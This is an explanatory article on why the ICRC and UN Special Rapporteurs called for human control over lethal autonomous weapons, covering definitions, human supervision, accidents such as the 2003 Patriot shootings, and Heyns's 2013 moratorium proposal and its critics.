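# Why the ICRC and UN bodies called for human control over lethal autonomous weapons

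## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the bodies that called for human control

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People usually decide where it will operate and for how long, but its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when. Armed forces have used some such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. The international dispute is mainly about weapons that would search wider areas for longer and might attack people directly.

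Two documents shaped much of that dispute. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served the UN as an independent human rights expert, wrote the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), which asked states to declare moratoria, or temporary halts, on parts of the technology. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to uphold the laws of war, argued in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force, both to obey the law and to satisfy ethical concerns.

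### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC's working definition counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, however crude or sophisticated it is otherwise. The ICRC calls these two tasks "critical functions". Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes any use of force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. An aircraft that can take off, navigate and land by itself does not meet the definition as long as a person selects the target.

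Heyns defined "lethal autonomous robotics" (LARs) as robotic weapons that can "select and engage targets" with no more human involvement after someone has switched them on. "Engage" is the military word for attack, so the two definitions are nearly the same. The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wanted a ban, already used Heyns's definition, so people on opposite sides of the argument were talking about roughly the same weapons.

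The definitions differ on borderline cases. In its current position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC treats landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim's presence or weight sets them off, without a soldier deciding on the explosion. The ICRC adds that an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside both definitions. It may have an autopilot, but human operators must select its targets and fire its weapons, as the ICRC explained in an early set of questions and answers. The word "drone" means only an aircraft with nobody on board, so a drone whose software also selected targets and fired would be an autonomous weapon.

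The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if the particular thing it will hit is still undecided when someone activates it. It excludes cruise missiles because somebody chooses the particular target before launch, even though the missile can fly a long way with nobody steering it and may take a good deal of time to reach the target. It also excludes a weapon that "locks on" to a target already defined for it.

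Decision-support systems are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. These programs sift large amounts of data and propose or rank targets for a human, who then decides. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI, the ICRC lists them separately from autonomous weapons and warns that people may rely too heavily on their output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The ICRC had already pointed out in 2018 that the human decision loses much of its meaning if nobody checks this output against other information before authorising an attack. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds still formally selects the targets, so the weapon used is not autonomous, but many of the worries about autonomous weapons also apply to that officer's work.

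### Target signatures

If nobody picks out the particular target, the weapon finds one by matching what its sensors detect against a technical description called a target signature, or "target profile" in the ICRC's recent papers. The sensors may measure heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions, and the weapon attacks when the readings fit the description.

Mines are the simplest case. In a podcast, Article 36, a British organisation that works on the harm weapons do, put the signature of an anti-personnel mine at perhaps five or ten kilograms of pressure, and that of an anti-vehicle mine at perhaps 30 or 50 kilograms, or more. A soldier and a child both weigh more than ten kilograms, so the anti-personnel mine's signature does not distinguish between them. A missile-defence system uses a more detailed description, such as a radar signature moving at a certain speed in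 a certain direction.

The ICRC used the example of an armoured vehicle to explain how an autonomous weapon changes the user's decision. Someone firing a weapon under direct or remote control chooses to attack a particular vehicle at a particular place and time, while someone activating an autonomous weapon authorises an attack on any vehicle that fits a description, anywhere within a set area and at any time over a set number of minutes or hours. Even if the description is narrowed to one model of armoured vehicle, the user does not know which vehicle the weapon will attack, or exactly where or when.

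That ignorance matters more in some surroundings than in others. A warship's gun that fires only at objects approaching at missile speed over empty sea is unlikely to hit anything unexpected, but a weapon that circles above a town for hours looking for a certain kind of truck is much more likely to, because traffic moves and people get in and out of vehicles. The ICRC therefore treats a longer period and a wider area as major sources of uncertainty between activation and attack.

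### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of autonomy often define the human role in relation to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, processes the information and acts. A human in the loop must approve each attack, as the operator of a remotely piloted drone does. A human on the loop monitors the weapon and can override it. A human out of the loop takes no part after activation. Heyns presented these as points on a continuum, and noted that even in the last case people would remain in a "wider loop", because they program the weapon's goals and decide whether to activate it.

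Heyns gave two reasons for distrusting the middle position, in which a human supervises the weapon and can step in. Robots often process information in nanoseconds, so the attack may be over before the supervisor can react. The supervisor may also have no practical access to the information behind the machine's output, and so no grounds for stepping in. Heyns argued that in either case, in effect, the supervisor is out of the loop and the weapon is fully autonomous.

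According to the ICRC, almost every autonomous weapon now in use, with the major exception of mines, is supervised by a human operator who can intervene. If Heyns is right, whether that supervision is adequate also depends on how many seconds the operator has and what the screen shows. The ICRC similarly suggested in 2018 that an operator may need continuous awareness of the situation, a two-way communication link with the weapon and enough time to intervene. Diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for control that is legally and ethically sufficient, but they disagree about how much control that requires.

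### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Heyns and the ICRC differ over whether autonomous machines can be separated from automatic ones. Heyns describes an automatic system, such as a household appliance, as one that works in a structured and predictable environment. An autonomous system can work in an open and changing one, so its behaviour may be unpredictable, especially in the chaos of war or when it meets other autonomous systems. He adds that "autonomy" here does not imply anything like free will or moral agency.

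The ICRC reported that some people call a weapon's function autonomous if it involves choice, such as selecting among several targets, and automated if it does not, such as setting off a mine. The ICRC saw no clear technical line between the two, and observed that either kind of machine can take over what is functionally a decision to attack.

Heyns's own criterion partly supports the ICRC's position, because it depends on the environment as much as on the machine. With the same software, a system that fires at any fast incoming object will behave predictably in mid-ocean and much less predictably beside a busy airport. Still, predictability matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to switch a weapon on, and Heyns's distinction draws attention to it.

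The choice of term also affects whether such weapons are thought to exist already. Heyns described shipboard guns that automatically detect, track and engage missiles, but wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. The ICRC agreed about the hardware but counted defences of that sort among existing autonomous weapons. Rules written for Heyns's category would deal mostly with future weapons. Because the ICRC's category is broader, rules written for it have to distinguish tolerable from intolerable weapons among those that armies already own.

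### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but restricts whom they may attack, which weapons they may use and how much harm they may cause to civilians. The rules most relevant to autonomous weapons appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC holds that they also bind states as customary law.

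Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank or warship meets that test by its nature, while a hotel may meet it when troops are staying there and stop meeting it when they leave.

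Combatants are protected too once they are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". The term covers combatants who have surrendered, been captured, or been left defenceless by wounds or sickness. Attacking them is unlawful, and a combatant can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

The proportionality rule in IHL forbids launching an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Some harm to civilians can therefore be lawful. The attacker has to judge this before the attack, based on what is foreseeable, and has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage without a common unit for measuring them.

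Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The attacker must verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that will do less harm, and give a warning where circumstances permit. Even after planning ends, the attacker must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules. The law requires what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible at the time, considering both military and humanitarian factors.

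In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC stressed that the humans using a weapon, never the weapon itself, must comply with IHL. So a claim that a machine "complies with the law" is shorthand for saying that a commander could lawfully use it in a given place, for a given time, against a given kind of target.

Heyns also relied on international human rights law, which prohibits the arbitrary taking of life in both peacetime and war. That gave him reason to consider the use of autonomous weapons by police as well as by armies.

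### The ICRC, the Special Rapporteur and the Geneva forum

The ICRC is an independent and neutral organisation, separate from the UN, with offices in more than 90 countries. *Operationalising human control*, written by ICRC staff and published by Grounded Curiosity, describes its international mandate as assisting and protecting the victims of armed conflict. The ICRC cannot make law or give orders to states. Its influence comes from its work in war zones, its expertise in IHL and its long part in negotiations over weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC said that it starts from a weapon's effects on civilians and combatants, and that it considers foreseeable effects if the weapon has not yet been deployed. This approach led it to comment on autonomous weapons when they had wounded few people or none.

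A Special Rapporteur is an expert selected by the UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, to examine a particular subject or country. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Special Rapporteurs serve for up to six years, are not UN staff and receive no pay from the UN. *Special Procedures*, a guide from Northeastern University's Center for Global Law and Justice, explains that they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their own countries.

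Heyns's post dates from 1982. According to a UN history in the archive of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, the post's title gained the word "extrajudicial" in 1992, when the UN's human rights commission took a broader approach to the mandate. Heyns, a human rights lawyer, took up the subject of robots because his post dealt with unlawful killing. His report gives the view of one expert, although it carries a UN document number and newspapers tend to call such texts "UN reports". He could recommend moratoria and call for a panel to study the matter, but neither the UN nor any state had to act on what he wrote.

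States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners hoped to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. Since 2017 most of the work has taken place in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which, despite its name, consists of government delegations. The group can draft and recommend a text, but only a meeting of the treaty's member states can adopt one.

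There are 128 members, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November 2026 review conference. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and left its legal status open.

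## Weapons and accidents known before the calls

Heyns in 2013 and the ICRC in 2018 had few autonomous weapons to study, and nearly all attacked objects rather than people. They could also draw on accidents with highly automated air defences, failures of civilian automation and long experience with landmines. Neither discussed this material at length. Heyns gave six weapons and prototypes a few lines each, and the ICRC mentioned the best-documented military accidents only in footnotes.

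### Phalanx and C-RAM

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report of a meeting of government and independent experts, describes how such weapons work. A radar detects an incoming projectile or aircraft, and a computer estimates its path, aims the gun and fires without anyone approving the individual shot. The crew switches the weapon on, watches it, and may be able to switch it off after a malfunction or an unintended attack. At least 30 states owned such weapons by 2016, and some models dated from the 1980s.

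The Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) uses similar technology to protect military bases on land. A speaker told the meeting that the commander decides when to activate it, oversees it while it runs and can stop an attack at any time. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where the gun may fire. Rounds that miss their target destroy themselves, which reduces the danger to people below. The speaker said no civilian harm had been reported in 11 years.

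C-RAM's record supports the view that a weapon can choose and attack its own targets without much danger to civilians, at least if its task is narrow. The ICRC noted that many existing weapons attacked only vehicles and other objects, in simple and fairly predictable surroundings, and ran for limited periods. C-RAM's good record is therefore partly due to the restrictions on its use, and is weak evidence of how safe a weapon without them would be.

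Human supervision probably contributes less to this safety than it seems to. When the experts discussed whether anyone would have time to intervene, the only answer was that C-RAM operated for limited times. The ICRC conceded in 2018 that even someone constantly supervising weapons this fast may be able to act only after a bad attack, in time to prevent the next one. Another speaker at the 2016 meeting said Iron Dome, an Israeli system that fires interceptor missiles, stopped almost 90% of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

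### Harpy and the Korean sentry guns

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, which the ICRC describes as something between a missile and an unmanned aircraft. Its users choose an area and a time period, then launch it. Harpy searches for radar emissions that match the signatures in its memory and attacks the source without further guidance. Harop, a related weapon, can also work by remote control.

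Harpy is the weapon on Heyns's list closest to those that worry critics, because its users do not know which radar it will hit or when. A radar's signature can in principle distinguish an air-defence radar from an airport's, but it contains no information about who is nearby when the weapon arrives. The ICRC contrasted a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering to show how much time in the air matters.

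The sentry guns in the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea came closest to being autonomous weapons that attack people. Heyns reported that humans operated these Samsung Techwin robots, which detected targets with infrared sensors, but that the robots also had an "automatic mode". In 2016 the ICRC listed another South Korean design, the Super aEgis, as able to attack either by remote control or autonomously. A participant at that year's meeting replied that the Korean guns kept a human in the loop to launch each attack. By 2018 the ICRC believed that every sentry gun in the field still needed a human to authorise an attack remotely, even if the gun identified the target by itself.

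On that understanding, the deployed guns were not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, since they performed only one of the two critical functions. They mattered because little would have to change to make them autonomous. The ICRC pointed out that a software upgrade might be enough to let a weapon that can already select targets attack them as well. An outside observer would have trouble noticing the upgrade because the gun would look the same.

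### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on it for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explained that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

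Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down long-range missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Safeguard would have met little except enemy missiles at that height, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its rules for attack too "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. The Army dropped that instruction in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an attack. Hawley's 1992 paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode had no effect.

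Early on 23 March 2003, local time, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should answer with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

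The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry listed many contributing factors:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and so were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the airmen did not know about.
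- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Although people launched the missile, the inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, by which it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

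The second shooting came on 2 April, after commanders had tried to prevent a repeat. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone had checked again. Electromagnetic interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who was supervising several batteries from battalion level, ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile used its seeker to search for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

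Officials and experts disagreed about who was to blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. But US Central Command's investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not identify the procedures, so it is hard to tell how far the two accounts conflict.

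The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of the nine did any damage. Patriot also mistakenly engaged coalition aircraft twice. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so this was roughly one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but it was also two of Patriot's eleven engagements. The board judged that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. It asked for more operator involvement and control, better IFF, and better sharing of information between air defences.

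People played a part in both cases. One crew fired because of a wrong classification, and one officer gave an order without realising that it would cause a launch. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. People are also poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works, a job that an Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley did not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

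Heyns did not mention these shootings, although summaries of the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board's findings had been public for years. He warned more generally that autonomous systems can be brittle and that even unlikely errors can be catastrophic. The ICRC cited Hawley's study twice in its footnotes, as evidence that weapons aimed at objects had also been involved in accidents and could endanger people.

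### Iran Air 655

Giving people more control does not always prevent this kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a computerised system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles, but the captain decided to fire. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. US Navy investigators later found that members of the crew had reported the aircraft descending, although Aegis had correctly tracked it as climbing.

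Neither Heyns's 2013 report nor the ICRC's 2018 report cites the case. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a later study of air defence systems, covers it together with the Patriot shootings in a chapter on the operator's role in targeting decisions.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can point out that the computer on the *Vincennes* had the right data and the humans misread it. But a computer could not have determined from correct height data whether the aircraft was civilian, and nobody knows what Aegis would have done if the captain had left the decision to it. The case is also difficult for people who want human control, because the ship had a human in the loop and 290 people still died. A person's approval is a much weaker safeguard if that person has only a few minutes, expects an attack and is hearing wrong reports from the crew.

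### Mines

Soldiers who lay a mine know where it is but not who will set it off or when, so in effect they do not decide to attack that particular person. The ICRC wrote that this could be seen as a primitive form of delegating the decision to kill to a machine. It cited the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which accepts that mines may count as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

Unless a mine has a mechanism that destroys or disables it, it stays active indefinitely and the user cannot switch it off. Those mechanisms were not always reliable. The ICRC saw this as a strong argument for supervising autonomous weapons constantly and being able to deactivate them.

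Heyns argued that machines lack both morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over humans, and he added that this was among the reasons for the ban on landmines. The ICRC's history only partly supports that claim. In the debates that led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, the ICRC spoke of "landmine carnage", and campaigners drew on evidence from the people who treated the victims. The ICRC also observed that earlier arguments over weapons had concerned their effects, whereas the arguments over autonomous weapons also concern the process of killing. The mine ban is therefore good evidence that states will outlaw a weapon whose users cannot control the harm it does, but weaker evidence that they object in principle to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines.

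The comparison has other limits. An ordinary mine does not move or search, so an army can record where it is and clear it later. A mobile autonomous weapon could attack anywhere in a wide area, but its users could restrict it to a few minutes, watch it and call it back, which nobody can do with an ordinary mine. Some sea mines fall in between. The US Navy's CAPTOR, no longer in service, stayed tethered to the seabed like an ordinary mine but chose among targets much as Harpy does. It listened for sounds that matched a submarine's signature and then launched a torpedo.

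### Civilian accidents and three problems of supervision

In 2018 the ICRC also used accidents outside war to explain what can go wrong when people interact with automated machines. It named three problems, which fit some of the accidents better than others.

The ICRC's civilian example of automation bias was car "autopilot" systems, whose drivers had accidents because they relied too heavily on the systems' limited abilities. The Tornado shooting is a military example, but "bias" may be a harsh word for what the crew that fired did. They had checked the IFF and received no answer, they had been trained to trust the system, and they lacked the communications that might have given them a reason to doubt it.

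The ICRC used the word "surprises" for cases where people have to take back control without fully understanding what the machine is doing. It cited Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misunderstood the situation and put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. In the F/A-18 shooting, the tactical director similarly gave an order without having the batteries' mode in mind. Freedburg (2017), a defence journalist, had already argued that operators of Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets could not switch quickly enough from monitoring the computer to directing it. Hawley added that the problem gets worse over time, since operators who rarely control a system by hand lose the skill.

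The "moral buffer" is operators' tendency to treat the machine as a legitimate authority and shift moral responsibility for the outcome onto it. The ICRC took the idea from a 2006 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, who wrote only that highly automated decision-support systems can "possibly" have this effect. The moral buffer has the least support of the three problems. The pilots and drivers in the civilian cases were not deciding whether to kill anyone. Hawley described how much the Patriot crews trusted their system, but his study did not examine whether they felt less responsible because of it.

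The ICRC's remaining example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. The ICRC wrote that automated trading systems had caused such crashes too quickly for anyone to prevent, and in ways the traders overseeing them could not predict. Heyns had raised a related worry in 2013 about encounters between opposing forces' autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because an attack cannot be undone the way the exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades.

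These examples show that such failures happen, including to trained professionals, but not how often they happen. The ICRC gave no accident rates for cars, aircraft or markets with and without automation, so its examples cannot show whether automation causes more deaths than it prevents.

### No anti-personnel weapon to examine

As far as the ICRC knew in 2018, armed forces had used autonomous weapons only against objects such as projectiles, vehicles and aircraft. These attacks could still kill people in or near the targets. But there was no known case of a weapon classifying a particular person, without human input, as a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

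The Patriot accidents are a poor substitute for that evidence. A military aircraft can carry equipment that identifies it as friendly, and it can follow agreed routes, speeds and heights on its way home. Civilians on foot have no equivalent. A machine would probably classify people less reliably than aircraft, and the ICRC thought it highly doubtful that anyone could program a weapon to recognise enemy combatants. In 2018 this was still a prediction based on the technology of the time, and nobody had observed such a weapon in combat.

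Supporters of autonomous weapons also lacked evidence. They mainly argued that greater precision would mean fewer civilian deaths, and the ICRC replied that this remained contentious without supporting evidence. Secrecy made it harder for anyone outside the armed forces to check either view. Heyns noted that states concealed much of their development work, and the ICRC's statement about sentry guns covered only what it had been able to find out. The reports from Libya, Gaza and Ukraine that later changed the discussion concern events after 2018.

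## The UN Special Rapporteurs' call for a moratorium

The UN's human rights experts began examining autonomous weapons through their work on drones. According to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a handbook chapter on the Special Rapporteurs' work, Asma Jahangir asked the US government in November 2002 to explain how a missile strike that killed six men in a car in Yemen complied with the law. Her successor, Philip Alston, pressed it about such killings for years. In 2010 he became the first Special Rapporteur to write about machines that might choose their own targets.

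### Alston's request for an expert group

Alston's August 2010 report to the United Nations General Assembly covered robots ranging from bomb-disposal vehicles to armed drones. The United States' fleet of unmanned aircraft rose from fewer than 50 in 2000 to more than 6,000 in 2008. People still chose the targets and fired the weapons, but Alston expected that robots would be able to kill without direct human control in the foreseeable future. He thought human rights groups had neglected the subject because it sounded like science fiction, few of them understood the technology, and much of the information stayed inside military research establishments.

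One of Alston's examples shows how little humans might be left to do. Since about 2007 Israel had mounted remote-controlled machine guns on watchtowers along its border with Gaza. Sensors found a possible target, and a soldier in a command centre tracked the person and decided whether to shoot. Alston cited press reports of several killings. In one incident in March 2010, one person was killed and four were injured, and it was unclear whether they were farmers or gunmen. The press also reported plans for a "closed loop" in which nobody would need to intervene between detection and killing.

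Alston also worried about how armies tested and supervised robots. The US military acknowledged that it had sent some to Iraq and Afghanistan without establishing their reliability in the usual way, because it wanted to save soldiers' lives. Alston cited research in which operators performed 50% worse on average when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at a time.

Alston asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of state representatives, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. The group would consider whether to require that robotic weapons be at least as safe as comparable crewed weapons, that armies test them before deployment, and that they carry recorders to help investigators. It could also consider whether full automation of lethal force should ever be permissible. Alston did not ask states to stop anything in the meantime. He believed that engineers could take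 account of human rights from the start if pressed.

### Heyns's case for a pause

In April 2013 Heyns repeated the request for an expert group and added the moratorium. He conceded a good deal to the weapons' supporters. Robots would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, he wrote, and their digital records might make killings easier to investigate. He thought they could probably comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. So he did not claim that states already knew enough to reject the weapons for good. His argument for stopping anyway has three premises:

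- States find a weapon much harder to control once it is available and powerful interests have formed around it.
- Governments often abandon their early promises of restraint when a technology offers an advantage over an enemy.
- People who want to deploy autonomous weapons must show that a specific use is acceptable, and critics do not have to show that it is not.

Heyns based the claim about control on David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to write good rules for it. Later they know more, but by then its availability and the interests behind it may prevent them from acting. Heyns added that forecasts could be self-fulfilling, because governments invest according to the role they expect the weapons to play.

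The history of arms control supports a weaker version of this. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after armies had used both for decades, so a well-established weapon can still be controlled. But many people had died by then, and earlier bans might have saved them if anyone had known what to prohibit.

That condition is awkward for Heyns because Collingridge's dilemma applies in both directions. If it is too early to know the risks, it is also too early to draft good permanent rules. A temporary halt is a reasonable answer because a state can join one without deciding its final position. But a halt helps only if somebody uses the time to learn more, so the expert panel mattered as much as the moratorium.

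Heyns noted that governments able to build the weapons said they did not currently envisage using them, but he was not reassured. He wrote that armed forces had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and had ruled out attacks because of the expected consequences. His only source for both cases was a website about First World War fighter planes. Alston's work confirms that drones began as surveillance aircraft, and the CIA was using them to kill by 2002. This shows that their use changed, but not that any government had promised not to arm them.

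There was also some evidence that restraint can last. The Korean sentry guns had an "automatic mode" in 2013, but as far as the ICRC knew five years later, a human still had to authorise every attack. Heyns needed only the claim that restraint often fails, but two examples are weak evidence even for that. The premise also weakens the case for his remedy, because a national moratorium is itself a promise of restraint, and a government that would drop a policy statement under pressure might drop a moratorium as well. Heyns wanted an international body to monitor the situation and states to be open about how they review new weapons, which would have made backsliding easier to notice, but he proposed no inspections or penalties.

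The burden of proof is the most important of the three premises, because so much about these weapons was unknown in 2013 that whoever had to prove a case was likely to lose it. Heyns put the burden on those who would deploy the weapons because lives were at stake, and he wrote that "considerable proof" would be necessary. Existing law partly supported this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, although each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result.

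Supporters of autonomous weapons could answer that delay may also lead to deaths. Heyns reported the argument that if robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, armies might have a duty to use them. On that view, a state that holds back a more accurate weapon must also justify its decision. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that has proved accurate, but in 2013 nobody could point to one that had shown this accuracy against people.

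Heyns's proposal to halt testing posed a more practical difficulty, because a manufacturer would have had to prove that its weapon was safe without being allowed to test it. Alston, by contrast, had proposed tests before deployment. Heyns could have avoided the problem by allowing supervised trials, or by leaving the eventual framework to specify which tests states could carry out and who would observe them, but he did neither explicitly. He also held that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide to kill, no level of technical performance could justify deployment, so test results would not settle the matter in that case.

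### What the moratorium would have stopped

Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on all states to declare national moratoria until an international agreement established a framework for the weapons' future. At a minimum, states would stop testing, producing, assembling, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using them. Each government would impose its own moratorium, so states would not have to negotiate a treaty first.

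The list omits research and development. This seems deliberate, because elsewhere in the report Heyns included "research (basic or applied) and development" among the activities that arms control agreements typically restrict. He also described the freedom of scientific study as a powerful reason not to regulate research and development, while warning that the technology might advance almost unnoticed. The list also omits stockpiling, so a state could have kept any such weapons it already owned, as long as it did not use or transfer them. Because the call covered "at least" the listed activities, governments were free to halt others too.

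Many people nevertheless understood the call as one to halt development. In *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the campaigners at Article 36 described it as a moratorium on "the development" of the weapons. The UN added to the confusion with its press release of 30 May 2013, which Wittes (2013) reprinted in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*. The release announced a "global pause in the development and deployment" of lethal autonomous robots and left testing out of the list of activities.

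The difference matters much less for finished weapons than for software, because a company cannot take a weapon from prototype to service without building and testing it. A laboratory could have kept improving programs that recognise vehicles or people, many of which also have civilian uses. Heyns saw that the same robot might defuse bombs or carry a gun, and that experts had argued for regulating the intent or use instead of the technology. His moratorium would have let much of the underlying technology advance, and states could have quickly assembled weapons from it once the pause ended.

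The moratorium's effect on weapons already in service was less clear. When Heyns presented his report to the Council, the US delegate said that some existing weapons met its definition, citing Aegis and Patriot because both can attack incoming aircraft and missiles in a supervised autonomous mode. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) includes a transcript of the delegate's remarks. Read literally, a moratorium on "use" would have required crews to switch that mode off. Heyns can hardly have intended this, since he wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. But he gave no exemption for defensive weapons, and a government with warships to protect would have wanted one before agreeing to the moratorium.

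The moratorium also had no end date. Heyns wanted the expert panel to report within a year, so this may have seemed a minor point in 2013. States had still not agreed on a framework when the review conference of November 2026 ended, so a country that adopted his terms in 2013 would by then have been waiting more than 13 years.

### Moratorium, ban or regulation

Heyns sought a position between two camps. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had asked for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights Watch Report on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) said a more sweeping demand would be hard to write. On the other side, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2013), in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wanted codes of conduct to develop gradually from the existing laws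 of war while states kept building the weapons.

A moratorium stops lethal autonomous weapons for a time, without requiring states to decide first whether to ban them permanently or allow them under conditions. In principle this should attract undecided governments, but it may also satisfy nobody. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began work in April 2013, accepted the moratorium only as a first step towards a ban, and the International Association of Democratic Lawyers told the Council that it was "not a sufficient solution".

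Anderson and Waxman rejected the moratorium for many of the same reasons they rejected a ban. In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they praised Heyns for presenting the other side better than most advocates of a ban did, but made four objections. They argued that it would be hard in practice to distinguish autonomous weapons from highly automated ones. They expected that the states with the least invested in the technology would be the most likely to join, and that the actors whose conduct was most worrying would defect. They also thought the UN's human rights officials were the wrong people to lead, because states would pay more attention to rules negotiated among the countries developing the weapons.

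The two rapporteurs' reports show how hard it is to define autonomous weapons. Alston listed Israel's Harpy among weapons with a "man in the loop", and three years later Heyns described it as an autonomous weapon that users could fire and forget. If two holders of the same office could classify one weapon differently, governments with an interest in the answer would surely do so too. But this problem affects any rule about autonomous weapons, including the national regulations that Anderson and Waxman preferred.

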